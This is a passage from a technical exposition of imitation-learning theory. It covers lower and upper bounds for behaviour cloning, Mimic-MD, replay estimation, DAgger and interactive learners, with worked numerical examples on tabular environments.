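
- The first plays the top action on the list wherever the demonstrations contain a visit, and a uniformly random action elsewhere. Averaged over datasets, it has the same value as Mimic-Emp, because the recorded actions at a state are independent draws from one distribution and it makes no difference on average whether a policy plays the first of them or one picked at random.
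- The other policy plays the top action on every list, including those that no demonstration reached. No real learner could do this. Averaged over the lists, its value is exactly the expert's.

The two policies behave identically until they reach an unrecorded state. Mimic-Emp's expected loss is therefore at most H times the probability that the second policy visits such a state during an episode.

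The logarithm comes from bounding the probability that the second policy visits a state missing from the demonstrations. The policy visits a given state with probability p, and all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. These events are not independent, because the policy and the demonstrations use the same lists, so the proof can't multiply the two probabilities. It bounds the probability of both events happening by the smaller of the two, which is at most log(N)/N. Summing over states and steps gives |S|H log(N)/N, and the loss per failed run adds another factor of H, for a total of |S|H² log(N)/N.

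The lower bound also covers stochastic experts, so the upper and lower bounds for them differ by a factor of order log N. The gap can be large. With 102 states, 100 steps and 99,999 demonstrations, |S|H² log(N)/N is about 117, which exceeds the 100 points available in an episode, so the guarantee for stochastic experts gives no information. With the same number of demonstrations, behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert loses at most 1.9 points.

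### Ways to get the construction wrong

The bound depends on each part of the family, and small changes to the family can ruin the bound. The figures below use the same example with N = 999, where the correct family gives an average loss of 55.

If a designer makes all the states equally likely, the loss falls exponentially as N grows, as it does in a warehouse with a fixed p. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* illustrates the weakness of behaviour cloning with an environment of this kind, where the expert's action always leads to a uniformly random state in the top row, but the illustration works because there are few demonstrations. With 101 equally likely states and 999 demonstrations, the chance that a given state is missing from the demonstrations at a given step is only about 0.00005, and the average loss falls to 0.12.

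The bad state b matters just as much. If a wrong action forfeits only the current reward and the next state is again drawn from ρ, the learner loses g points per step and 1.84 points per episode, a bound that is linear in H. The bound is also linear if every action quickly leads out of b.

The designer must also choose the environment and the expert together. If the designer fixes the environment and randomises only the expert, most experts will take wrong actions and soon end up in b. A learner that fails to copy them may then do as well as they do, or better.

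The family also must not contain patterns that the learner can use, because the learner may know how the designer built the family even though it doesn't know the environment. If left is the correct action in 90% of the table's entries, a learner can guess left everywhere and fail only one time in ten, which reduces the average loss from 55 to about 16.5. For the same reason, ρ must not depend on the table. If carts reached some junctions only when left was safe there, the learner could infer the correct action from its position.

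The last mistake is in the original construction. The common state receives probability 1 − (|S| − 2)/(N + 1), which is negative when N is smaller than |S| − 3. With 102 states and 49 demonstrations, the 100 rare states would each have probability 1/50. They would add up to 2, and the common state would have probability −1. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, point out this problem in a closely related construction with |S| − 1 rare states and repair it by capping the probability of each. For the family here, the corresponding choice is

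probability of each rare state = min(1/(N + 1), 1/(|S| − 2)).

When demonstrations are scarce, the rare states now share all the probability equally and the common state gets none. In the example with 49 demonstrations, each rare state has probability 1/100 and is missing from the demonstrations at a given step with probability 0.99^49 ≈ 0.61. The average loss is about 98 of the 100 points. In general, the missing mass is at least 1/e whenever N + 1 is below |S| − 2. The theorem's lower bound is only of order H in this range, because |S|H²/N is larger than H, and the repaired family has a loss of that order. The flaw was therefore in the construction, not the theorem, but it still affects anyone who uses the original formula in a simulation or a new proof when demonstrations are scarce.

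### Two adaptations from 2026

Zhang and colleagues needed the repair because they divide demonstrations among many tasks. They study a robot planner that uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. To support this approach, they compare planning with imitation on tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards. A demonstration of one task gives no information about the expert's actions in another, so K demonstrations for |C| tasks amount to about K/|C| per task. With many tasks, this number can easily fall below the number of states.

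They draw a separate hidden table for every task and simplify the dynamics, so that the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode and earns 1 for each right action. Every imitation learner then has an average suboptimality of at least

(H/e) · (1 − 1/|A|) · min(1, (|S| − 1)/(K/|C| + 1)).

A learner that fixes its allocation of demonstrations in advance cannot improve its average by concentrating them on a few tasks. The probability of missing a rare state is a convex function of the number of demonstrations, so the tasks that receive fewer lose more on average than the others gain. With 101 states, two actions, 100 steps and 99,900 demonstrations, the bound is about 0.018 points for a single task and 1.84 points for a hundred tasks. The bound is linear in H because the state never changes after the start, and the same bound holds for a learner that knows the dynamics.

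Zhang and colleagues compare this with a planner that explores the shared dynamics and reaches a loss of order 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. The planner's advantage depends on its ability to evaluate the reward for any new task. They acknowledge that if it had to learn each reward separately, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. The comparison also favours planning only when |C| is at least of order H⁴|S||A|/ε, where ε is the target loss. For 100 steps, 101 states, two actions and a target of one point, this is about 20 billion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. So the theorem shows that the number of tasks matters for imitation, but it gives little support for planning at realistic sizes.

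*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (May 2026) extends the hidden-action construction to two experts with different priorities, such as speed and safety. The experts agree in some states and choose different actions in others. Data from one expert can therefore help the learner imitate the other, but only where they agree. The learner's loss is its shortfall from the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the effective horizon.

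The lower bound is a sum with one term for each group of states. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the two experts' datasets, which in this paper count single state-action pairs instead of full trajectories, and let p₁ and p₂ set how heavily each expert uses the common states, where they agree. Leaving aside the caps that keep each term below the largest possible loss, the bound for imitating expert 1 is of order

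(1/(1 − γ)²) · [ common states/(N₁ + N₂ · p₂/p₁) + diverging states/N₁ ].

The second expert's data appear only in the term for the common states, where they count in proportion to how often that expert visits those states. Suppose N₁ = 100 and N₂ = 900. If both experts visit the common states equally often, the learner has the equivalent of 1,000 samples there. If expert 2 visits them a hundredth as often as expert 1, the learner has the equivalent of only 109. The paper's algorithm, which pools the data except in states where it has observed disagreement, has a matching upper bound. In the paper's 100 trials on the hard instance, the algorithm's advantage over cloning each expert separately grows as the other expert's data cover the common states better.

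## When the learner knows or can simulate the dynamics

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can solve the hidden-action family without demonstrations, because the probabilities show which action avoids the pit at each junction. Its loss is zero instead of 55 points out of 100.

A hard family for the known-dynamics setting must use the same starting distribution and transition probabilities in every environment. The environments can differ in the expert's policy and the reward, which the learner never sees.

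### States that the agent never leaves

For this purpose, the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues makes every state absorbing, as in the multi-task family of Zhang and colleagues, so the agent never leaves its starting state. The designer again draws the expert's actions uniformly and gives each rare state probability 1/(N + 1), but there are now |S| − 1 rare states because the family has no bad state. The expert's action earns 1 and any other action earns 0. An example is a cart that stands at one loading bay for the whole run and has to press the right button at each step.

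A demonstration that starts in a given state shows the expert's actions there at all H steps. If no demonstration starts there, the learner knows nothing about that state and fails at each step with probability 1 − 1/|A|. Multiplying the resulting loss by the expected missing mass gives

average suboptimality ≥ (1 − 1/|A|) · H · (|S| − 1)/(e(N + 1)).

Theorem 6.2 of the 2020 paper gives a lower bound of order |S|H/N, capped at order H when demonstrations are scarce. In the example with 102 states, two actions and 100 steps, the bound is 1.9 points at N = 999 and 0.019 points at N = 99,999.

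The bound is only linear in H, as in the hidden-action family without its bad state. A loss of order H² requires wrong actions to lead to worse states, and a learner that knows the dynamics can see where each action leads.

### Copying where possible and matching elsewhere

Rajaraman and colleagues also designed an algorithm for this setting, Mimic-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. It assumes a deterministic expert and works as follows:

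1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert at every state and step recorded in D₁.
3. Look at the runs in D₂ that have visited a state missing from D₁ by step t. For each state and action, count how many of these runs are in that state and take that action at step t.
4. For each candidate policy, compute the corresponding probabilities from the known dynamics. Return the candidate for which the absolute differences from the frequencies in D₂ have the smallest sum.

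Suppose 60 of 500 runs in D₂ leave the recorded states, and 40 of those 60 end up on one track and 20 on another. The algorithm then looks for actions at the unrecorded states that take about 8% of its own runs to the first track and 4% to the second, even though it may not know what the expert did at each fork.

The learner needs the second half of the data to estimate how often the expert's runs pass through states missing from D₁. No run in D₁ passes through these states, so an estimate from D₁ would be zero whatever the true frequency.

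The expert and the learner behave identically as long as they stay in states recorded in D₁, so only runs that leave those states can cause a loss. Since D₁ has N/2 runs, the missing mass at each step is at most (8/9)|S|/N on average. The probability q that the expert has left the recorded states by step t is therefore at most (8/9)|S|t/N.

The learner uses D₂ to estimate where the expert goes in those runs. The frequency of an event with probability p in N/2 runs differs from p by at most √(2p/N) on average. A deterministic expert uses at most |S| state-action pairs at each step, and their probabilities in those runs add up to q, so the errors add up to at most √(2|S|q/N). Substituting the bound on q gives (4/3)|S|√t/N.

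The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the returned policy fits D₂ at least as well as the expert's does. The distance between the learner and the expert is therefore at most twice the error in D₂. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both policies leave the recorded states equally often, so the loss at each step is at most half that distance. The two factors cancel, and summing over the steps gives

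expected suboptimality ≤ (4/3) · (|S|/N) · (√1 + √2 + … + √H) ≈ (8/9)|S|H^(3/2)/N.

The rate is 1/N because the algorithm only has to estimate a small part of the distribution. Without copying, q would be 1 and the calculation would give a loss of order H√(|S|/N). Mimic-MD achieves the smaller of this rate and the H^(3/2) rate, which is smaller once N exceeds about |S|H, or 10,200 demonstrations in the example.

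The following table compares these bounds with the offline ones from the previous section, in points out of 100:

| Demonstrations | Lower bound, known dynamics | Upper bound for Mimic-MD | Lower bound, offline | Upper bound for behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1.9 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.19 | 9.1 | 8.75 | 19 |
| 99,999 | 0.019 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.9 |

At H = 100, the upper bound for Mimic-MD is about the same as the loss that an offline learner cannot avoid, although the rates alone suggest that knowing the dynamics might reduce the loss by a factor of √H = 10. The 2020 proof has even larger constants, which give a bound of 5.4 points at N = 99,999, more than behaviour cloning can lose. These bounds show a clear advantage from knowing the dynamics only at much longer horizons.

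The 2020 paper left open whether a computer could find the best candidate efficiently. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues rewrote the search as a linear programme whose variables are the probabilities of each state-action pair at each step (20,400 in the example). As printed, the programme compares these probabilities with frequencies from all runs in D₂, including runs that never left the recorded states. An implementation should first subtract from each variable the probability of reaching that pair through recorded states only, which is the same for every candidate, and count only the D₂ runs that left those states.

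For stochastic experts, the 2020 paper has no better guarantee with known dynamics than without them.

### Matching alone is not enough

Many practical imitation algorithms seek a policy whose state-action frequencies match those in the demonstrations, without requiring it to copy the recorded actions. The 2020 paper conjectured that such algorithms cannot achieve the rate of Mimic-MD. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* confirms this for the standard version, empirical moment matching, with an example where the learned policy's expected return falls short of the expert's by order H/√N with constant probability.

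The example has two states. On the first step, the expert's action leads to either state with equal probability, while another action makes the second state more likely. The agent then stays in that state, receiving a reward of 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second.

With 10,000 demonstrations, the share of runs that end up in the second state is typically off by about half a percentage point. If the share is 50.5%, the algorithm plays the wrong action just often enough to reproduce it, and loses about half a point of reward over 100 steps. Behaviour cloning would lose nothing, because the demonstrations show the right action in both starting states thousands of times and it would copy that action.

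This lower bound applies to only one algorithm, but it shows that knowing the dynamics doesn't make the recorded actions redundant. The same paper notes that training both behaviour cloning and moment matching and keeping the better policy does not help either. If each run starts at random in one of two environments, one hard for behaviour cloning and the other hard for moment matching, both algorithms do badly overall.

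### Imitation is at least as hard as estimating the expert's value

The known-dynamics bounds so far differ by a factor of √H. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the H^(3/2) in the upper bound is unavoidable in a certain sense. Their proof compares imitation with estimating the expert's value J(π*) from the demonstrations, the dynamics and the reward function.

Suppose that, for any reward function r with values between 0 and 1, a learner's policy rarely falls short of the expert by more than ε. The learner doesn't see the reward, so it returns the same policy if the reward is 1 − r. Every policy's value under 1 − r is H minus its value under r, so a policy that beats the expert by more than ε under r falls short by more than ε under 1 − r. Since both are rare, the policy's value under r is usually within ε of the expert's. Anyone who knows r can compute that value and use it as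 an estimate of J(π*). So if J(π*) can't usually be estimated to within ε, no learner can perform this well for every r.

Conversely, if a learner has estimates of the expert's value that are accurate to within ε for all possible rewards at once, it can choose the policy whose worst shortfall from these estimates is smallest. It then loses at most 2ε.

For the lower bound, it is enough to find an environment where the expert's value is hard to estimate. The informal version of the proof uses four states:

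| State | What happens there | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | The cart moves to the fork with probability 1/N and otherwise stays | 0 |
| Fork | Red leads to the paying track, blue to the empty track | 0 |
| Paying track | The cart stays | 1 |
| Empty track | The cart stays | 0 |

An episode starts at the fork with probability 1/N and otherwise on the main track. For each time step, the designer flips a separate coin to set the expert's choice at the fork. The learner knows where both branches lead, so the expert's choices are all it doesn't know.

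At any given step, the cart is at the fork with probability of about 1/N, so N demonstrations miss the fork at that step with probability of about 0.37. With H = 100 and N = 10,000, the learner doesn't know the expert's choice at about 37 of the 100 steps. A choice of red at step t adds (H − t)/N to the expert's value, so the unknown choices have a variance of about

0.37 · (1/4) · (1² + 2² + … + 99²)/N².

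The standard deviation is about 0.017 points, or 0.17 · H^(3/2)/N. No estimate can remove this uncertainty, because the demonstrations contain no information about the missing coin flips.

The exponent 3/2 comes from errors that partly cancel. A learner that plays red half the time at the unknown steps will score above the expert at some of them and below at others. If the expert had chosen red at all of them, the learner would fall short by about 0.09 points, which is of order H²/N. If the expert's choices are random, the typical error is about a fifth of that, and this fraction shrinks as the horizon grows.

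The formal proof uses three states by letting the rewarded and unrewarded tracks lead back to the fork with a small probability. It shows that there are positive constants c and c′ such that, for three or more states and N at least 6H, every learner has an environment where it loses at least cH^(3/2)/N with probability at least c′. The printed proof mistakenly uses the number of steps where the fork appears in the demonstrations instead of the number where it is missing. Both fractions of steps stay above a fixed constant, so the rate still holds, but the proof does not justify its figure of 0.025 for c′.

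### What the bounds leave open

The 2021 theorem concerns the probability of a large loss, not the expected loss. The two can behave differently because the expert need not be optimal, so the learner can beat it on some datasets and offset losses on others. In the four-state example, Rajaraman and colleagues construct a policy that, on average, matches how often the expert reaches each state to within order log(NH)/N, so its expected loss is at most of order H log(NH)/N for any expert and any reward. The example therefore does not show that the expected loss must grow as H^(3/2). The lower bound on expected loss remains |S|H/N, and the upper bound remains |S|H^(3/2)/N.

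For the loss that a learner suffers with constant probability, the upper bound is |S|H^(3/2)/N up to logarithms, and the lower bound is H^(3/2)/N. Both grow at the same rate with the horizon, but they differ by a factor of |S|, which is about 100 with 102 states. Ignoring constants, the 2021 lower bound is larger than |S|H/N only if √H exceeds |S|. With 102 states, that requires more than 10,000 steps, so the 2021 bound matters most for small problems with long episodes.

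With two states, Mimic-MD has an expected loss of at most order H log H/N, which nearly matches the lower bound. If one of the two states is missing from the data at some step, the expert is almost certainly in the other, so there is little to estimate. At steps where the data contain both states, the learner knows the expert's policy, and the learner's earlier errors don't grow. With three states, one can be missing while the expert divides its time between the other two, and this division is much harder to estimate.

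### If the expert is optimal for the true reward

The value-estimation argument requires both r and 1 − r to be possible rewards. If the expert is known to be optimal for the true reward, they usually can't both be possible, because a policy that is best under r is worst under 1 − r.

The four-state example is then no longer difficult. If only one track gives a reward, an optimal expert always chooses red, and one recorded visit to the fork is enough to learn this. The designer could instead reward the expert's action at the fork, so that the coin flips remain unpredictable. But each wrong choice would lose only one point, and the cart would be at the fork in only about 1/N of runs at any given step.

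Rajaraman and colleagues prove that some learner loses at most order H log(NH)/N in this example with probability 0.99, whatever the reward, as long as the expert is optimal for it. The learner divides the episode into short blocks of steps. At the fork, it plays red as often as the expert did in the recorded visits from the same block, so its average rate of reaching the track with the reward nearly equals the expert's. Because an optimal expert never does worse than the learner, the loss is never negative, and a small expected loss implies that large losses are rare.

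Their algorithm Mimic-Mixture extends this idea to any environment with known dynamics, but only for one target state at one time step. Among the policies that copy the known expert actions, it finds the one that reaches the target most often and the one that reaches it least often. It then picks one of the two at random, with a probability estimated from the demonstrations. If the two policies reach the target in 50% and 10% of runs and the expert does so in 30%, it should pick each with probability one half.

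This probability is hard to estimate. The expert's observed frequency might be 52%, for example, when no mixture of the two policies can exceed 50%. Capping the estimate at 50% can introduce an error of order √H/N. Mimic-Mixture instead estimates the numerator and denominator of the mixing probability from the same randomly thinned set of runs, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. If x is the difference between the two policies' chances of reaching the target, the average error is at most x · e^(−Nx/2), apart from an exponentially small term. This bound is largest at x = 2/N, where it equals 2/(eN). It stays small for every x because, as with the side door, the error does little harm when x is small and is unlikely when x is large.

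The error doesn't depend on the horizon. For environments with three states, an optimal expert and a reward only at the last step, the loss is therefore of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors, with probability 0.99.

Mimic-Mixture needs a different policy for each target state. If a single policy could match the expert's average frequency at all states and steps at once, its expected loss would be at most of order |S|H/N, and the gap in the expected-loss bounds would close. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues left open whether such a policy exists. The |S|H/N lower bound still holds if the expert is assumed to be optimal, because every expert in the loading-bay family is optimal. The experts in the hidden-action family are also optimal, so the assumption does not help an offline learner there either.

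### Acting in the environment without asking the expert

A robot in a laboratory may be able to practise without limit but unable to query the expert. Its access to the dynamics lies between the offline and known-dynamics settings. In the hidden-action family, such a learner can try a branch and see whether it leads to the pit. With two actions, each trial reveals the right one at that junction and step.

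An interactive learner with N + K episodes can do at least as well as a learner with N demonstrations and K practice episodes, because it can follow the expert in N episodes and ignore the expert's answers in the other K. The |S|H²/N lower bound also holds for interactive learners, so the practising learner's loss is at least of order min(H, |S|H²/(N + K)). Practice can therefore reduce the loss by a large factor only if the practice episodes greatly outnumber the demonstrations.

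The bound for known dynamics also applies when the learner can practice, because practice can't reveal more than the full transition table. To bring the loss below one point in the example with 102 states, the learner needs about 1,860 demonstrations in the loading-bay family, regardless of K. In the hidden-action family, it needs about 92,000 demonstrations and practice episodes combined.

Replay estimation, the method in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, uses simulated runs to improve moment matching. It splits the demonstrations and trains a cloned policy on one half. It then runs this policy many times in a simulator and keeps each run up to the first unfamiliar state, meaning one where the expert's action is unknown. These partial runs show where the expert goes as long as it stays in familiar states. For everything after the first unfamiliar state, the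 method uses the frequencies in the other half of the demonstrations. Finally, it looks for a policy that matches the combined estimate.

In the two-state example, estimating how often the expert ends up in the second state from 10,000 demonstrations gives a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. Simulating the recorded action a million times reduces the error to about 0.05 points, so the learner has much less reason to play the wrong action. In the tabular case, replay estimation with unlimited simulation has the same rate as Mimic-MD, up to logarithmic factors.

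Outside the tabular case, a learner may never see exactly the same state twice, so the paper replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a state was recorded with a weight between 0 and 1 for how accurately the cloned policy is likely to predict the expert's action. In practice, this weight can come from how much several separately trained clones disagree. The method multiplies the weights along a run, because one doubtful action makes everything after it doubtful. On simulated walking and hopping robots with added noise, replay estimation did better than plain moment matching.

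Unlimited simulation is a strong assumption if every practice episode takes place in the real world. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) bounds the number of demonstrations and the number of practice episodes separately. In adversarial imitation, an algorithm alternates between finding a reward under which the expert outperforms the learner and improving the learner under that reward. The paper's version also fits a model of the dynamics to its practice episodes. It plans with the most favourable model that still fits the data well, which encourages exploration.

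They scale rewards so that an episode earns at most 1 in total, and ε is the loss that the learner may incur. Let σ_E² be the variance of the expert's total reward, σ² the variance under the relevant policies more generally, and 𝒫 the set of dynamics that the learner considers possible. Up to constants and logarithms, their lower bounds are

demonstrations: σ_E²/ε², and practice episodes: σ²(log|𝒫|)² · e^(−N)/ε².

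In the analysis, the learner uses demonstrations to estimate the reward and practice to learn the dynamics. The algorithm matches the first bound except for a factor of log|ℛ|, where ℛ is the set of possible rewards. It needs about σ²d log|𝒫|/ε² practice episodes, where d measures the complexity of the set of models. The paper describes this as optimal up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are few.

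The factor e^(−N) severely weakens the bound on practice as the number of demonstrations N grows. For example, if σ² = 0.25, log|𝒫| = 100 and ε = 0.01, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound requires about 170,000 practice episodes with 5 demonstrations but less than one with 20. If the expert's total reward also has a variance of 0.25, the first bound requires 2,500 demonstrations, which makes the second bound negligible. Both bounds can matter at once only if the expert's total reward hardly varies from run to run while that of other policies does.

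For deterministic experts in tabular problems, Li and colleagues list an earlier algorithm, MB-TAIL (Xu et al., 2023). If the reward per step is again at most 1, it needs on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/ε demonstrations and |S|²|A|H³/ε² practice episodes. For a loss of one point in the running example, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 100,000 demonstrations and 21 billion practice episodes. Behaviour cloning would need about a million demonstrations and no practice. The lower bound on demonstrations and practice episodes combined is also about a million by the same rough calculation, so an algorithm that needs far fewer episodes than MB-TAIL may exist.

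## When the learner can question the expert

An interactive learner can ask the expert what to do in states the expert would never visit. How much the answers help depends on whether the learner can still recover from those states by acting well.

### Why training queries do not help on the hidden-action family

In the hidden-action family, an interactive learner that follows the expert's answers keeps reaching new states and getting the expert's answers there. If it departs from them, it spends the rest of the episode in the bad state b, where the answers are useless because every action has the same result. The learner also gains no information by departing, because the expert tells it the right action for that state either way. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that the most informative strategy is to follow the expert throughout, which produces N ordinary demonstrations.

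A short simulation turns this into a proof. Take any interactive learner. An offline learner with N demonstrations can run it as a subroutine, using one demonstration per training episode:

1. Show the interactive learner the first state of the demonstration and the expert's action there.
2. If it plays that action, show it the next state of the demonstration.
3. If it plays any other action, tell it that it is in b for the rest of the episode, and make up random expert actions for b.

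The interactive learner can't distinguish these random answers from the real expert's, because the designer also drew the expert's actions at b at random, and those actions affect neither rewards nor transitions. The final policy therefore has the same average loss as it would after training with the real expert. If an interactive learner could beat the offline minimax value on this family, an offline learner could too, which is impossible. In the 102-state example with N = 999, the unavoidable loss is still 55 points.

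The proof in the 2020 paper is longer and uses a recursion over time steps, which contains two slips that do not affect the theorem. An exponent counts the training runs that have fallen into b instead of those that have not, and the inequality at the end of the recursion is reversed.

Exploring makes matters worse here. Suppose the learner explores by departing from the expert's answer with probability 2% at each step. Only about 37% of its runs are still outside b at step 50, so it has about 371 useful answers for that step instead of 999. The missing mass at step 50 rises from 3.7% to 6.9%.

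### Recoverability

Let Q*ₜ(s, a) be the expected reward from step t onwards if the agent plays a in state s and the expert then takes over. The recoverability of an environment and its expert is

μ = max over t, s and a of [Q*ₜ(s, π*ₜ(s)) − Q*ₜ(s, a)],

with negative differences counted as zero. So μ is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert handles everything afterwards. A small μ means that recovery is easy. Changing what happens after a wrong action in the hidden-action family changes μ:

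| After a wrong action on step t | The expert can still earn | Loss | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays in b for good | 0 | H − t + 1 | H |
| The next state is a fresh draw from ρ | H − t | 1 | 1 |
| The agent takes a detour and loses k points in all | H − t + 1 − k | k | k |

The maximum covers every state, including those the expert never visits, so a single dead end can make μ as large as H. Ross and colleagues need the condition only at states the learner visits. They also give a case where μ doesn't grow with the horizon. If the effect of a slip on the expert's later states fades at an exponential rate δ per step, μ is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), which is about 10 for δ = 0.1.

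Definitions vary slightly between papers. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) also limits how much the learner can gain by departing from the expert, which matters when the expert is poor. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) multiplies μ by a measure of how far the learner's action is from the expert's. A slightly wrong steering angle, for example, may then do only a little harm.

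Which practice is useful also depends on whether the learner can recover. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) presents RECON, which uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict the states from which the current policy could get back to the expert's usual states, and practises in those. A version that simply sought out states where the model was uncertain did well early on but worse later, most clearly on a simulated walking task and a maze.

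### How DAgger uses the expert's answers

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to train a policy on the states it reaches itself. It works as follows:

1. Let the expert act for a few episodes, record its actions and fit a policy to them.
2. Run the fitted policy and ask the expert what it would have done at each state along the way.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole set.
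4. Repeat the last two steps, then return the policy that does best on fresh runs.

During the second step, the expert can also take control at random for a fraction of the time. This helps early on, when a bad policy would otherwise spend most of its runs in states that a better one would never visit. On the hidden-action family, the best fraction is 100%, which again gives ordinary demonstrations.

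The guarantee depends on the error rate ε at the states the learner visits, not those the expert visits:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μHε.

The proof compares a series of policies that use the learner for the first t steps and the expert for the rest, so the policy is the expert at t = 0 and the learner at t = H. Moving from t − 1 to t changes only who chooses the action on step t, because the expert takes over afterwards in both cases. The change therefore loses at most μ, and only if the learner errs on that step. The expected number of errors is Hε, so the H changes together lose at most μHε.

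For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 points if μ = 1 and 10 points if μ = 100. The second figure equals εH², the bound for behaviour cloning. So the guarantee removes a factor of H when μ is constant, but does not improve the dependence on H when μ is of order H.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives an example of why it matters where one measures errors. The agent loses no points in one good state and 1 point per step anywhere else. The expert plays a₁ in the good state and a₂ elsewhere, which leads straight back to the good state. Suppose a policy errs with probability 0.001 per step in the good state and always plays a₁ elsewhere, so it never returns. Its error rate on the expert's states is only 0.1%, because the expert never leaves the good state. But over 100 steps, it loses about 4.8 points on average and errs at about 5% of the states it visits. DAgger would reveal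 these errors and train the policy to play a₂ outside the good state.

When recovery takes k steps, the paper gives a loss of order kHε for DAgger, whereas behaviour cloning can still lose εH². DAgger can also lose εH² when recovery is impossible. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows the same with an environment called CLIFF, where an error rate of κ in a single state can produce a loss of order κH² even for an interactive learner. Like the three-state example, these results give the loss that follows from an error rate, but not the number of episodes the learner needs.

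Ross and colleagues show that with unlimited runs per training round, about μH rounds, up to logarithms, are enough for a loss of at most μHε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy in the class on all the states visited in training. With only a few runs per round, their bound on the number of rounds rises to order μ²H². For H = 100 and μ = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 250,000 rounds instead of 500. The added constant doesn't shrink with more rounds, so we can't tell from this analysis how quickly the loss falls with N.

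### A loss rate for interactive learners

In 2021, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues derived the missing rate in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*. They showed that, for deterministic experts in tabular problems, an interactive learner can achieve an expected loss of order μ|S|H/N, up to logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm keeps a probability for every action at each state and step. After each run, it shifts probability away from the actions that the expert rejected. A simpler learner shows where the rate comes from. On run i, it copies the expert's answers from earlier runs and guesses elsewhere. At a given step, it can err only in a state that no earlier run reached at that step. This can happen at most |S| times during training, because there are only |S| states. The N runs together therefore contain at most |S|H errors.

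After training, the learner picks one of its N policies at random and uses it for the whole episode. Each policy was fixed before its own training run, so it errs as often on average in a new run as it did in that one. The expected number of errors per episode is thus at most |S|H/N. Each loses at most μ, so

expected suboptimality ≤ μ|S|H/N.

The choice is random because extra answers don't always reduce errors. A new answer may take the policy past a familiar dead end and into a part of the environment it has never seen.

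Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for interactive learners. They multiply every reward in the hidden-action family by μ/H. The total reward in a run is then at most μ, so a wrong action can lose no more than that. The minimax loss and its lower bound shrink by the same factor, from order |S|H²/N to order μ|S|H/N when N is at least |S|H.

This proof makes recovery count as easy only by shrinking all the rewards. With μ = 1 and H = 100, the expert earns 1 point per episode, and the trap remains. The loading-bay family from the previous section gives the same rate for μ = 1 with full rewards. A wrong action there loses just one point, and questioning the expert doesn't help because the learner can't choose where its runs start.

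### Easy recovery that the demonstrations never show

Easy recovery may not help an offline learner at all. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the learner's loss can still be of order |S|H²/N even when μ is a small constant.

Their construction changes only the bad state. At each step, one action in b leads back to a random ordinary state, and every other action stays in b. The designer draws this recovery action at random, separately for each step. The expert would always play it in b, but never makes the mistake that leads there, so no demonstration shows which action it is. An offline learner that reaches b has to guess among |A| actions. If |A| is at least H, the learner has a constant probability of still being in b at the end of the episode.

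The paper states that this family has a recoverability μ of 1, but μ is 2 for the construction as printed. A wrong action loses one point of reward immediately and another on the next step, because the recovery action earns no reward. Giving the recovery action a reward of 1 makes μ exactly 1 and leaves the rate unchanged.

An interactive learner also falls into b, but it gets the expert's answer there and can use it in later runs. With 100 steps, it needs only 100 answers to know the way out at every step. The figures below are for 102 states, 100 steps, 100 actions and μ = 1, in points out of 100. The offline column gives the exact average loss of the best learner on the repaired family. The lower bound for interactive learners comes from the loading bays, and the upper bound comes from the counting argument.

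| Episodes N | Offline loss with hidden recovery | Interactive lower bound | Interactive upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 62 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| 9,999 | 12.3 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| 99,999 | 1.34 | 0.037 | 0.10 |

With 99,999 episodes, questioning the expert reduces the loss on this family by a factor of at least 13. Both learners see at most 100 expert actions per episode, so the advantage comes from the states in which the learner sees those actions. The advantage also requires a policy that can differ from step to step. Foster and colleagues show that interaction need not help when the learner uses the same policy at every step, as the next section explains.

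This construction needs a large number of actions. With only two, the offline learner leaves b after two steps on average, and its loss at N = 999 falls from 62 points to about 3.5. A two-action version is possible if b is replaced with a corridor of seven states, where the right action leads one state further and the wrong one leads back to the entrance. A learner that guesses needs 254 steps on average to get through, while the expert needs seven. However, the corridor raises μ from 1 to about 8, and μ has to grow with the logarithm of the horizon.

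### Asking at deployment

All the learners discussed so far can question the expert only during training, and the policy they return must act alone. The lower bounds for interactive learners do not cover systems that can also question the expert during evaluation.

In the hidden-action family, suppose that a learner with 999 demonstrations asks the expert whenever it reaches an unrecorded state, then follows the answer. It never enters b, so its loss falls from 55 points to zero. It asks about 3.7 questions per run at first. With 99,999 demonstrations, it would ask about one question in every 27 runs. If the learner with 999 demonstrations remembers the answers, it asks at most about 3,700 questions in total, because that is how many rare states are missing from its table.

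Training queries could not prevent the loss because the final policy still had to guess in any state missing from the data. At deployment, the learner can ask the expert instead of guessing. If the expert's time is expensive, the learner should prioritize questions early in a run. With two actions, guessing in an unrecorded state loses up to 50 points on average at step 1, but only half a point at the last step.

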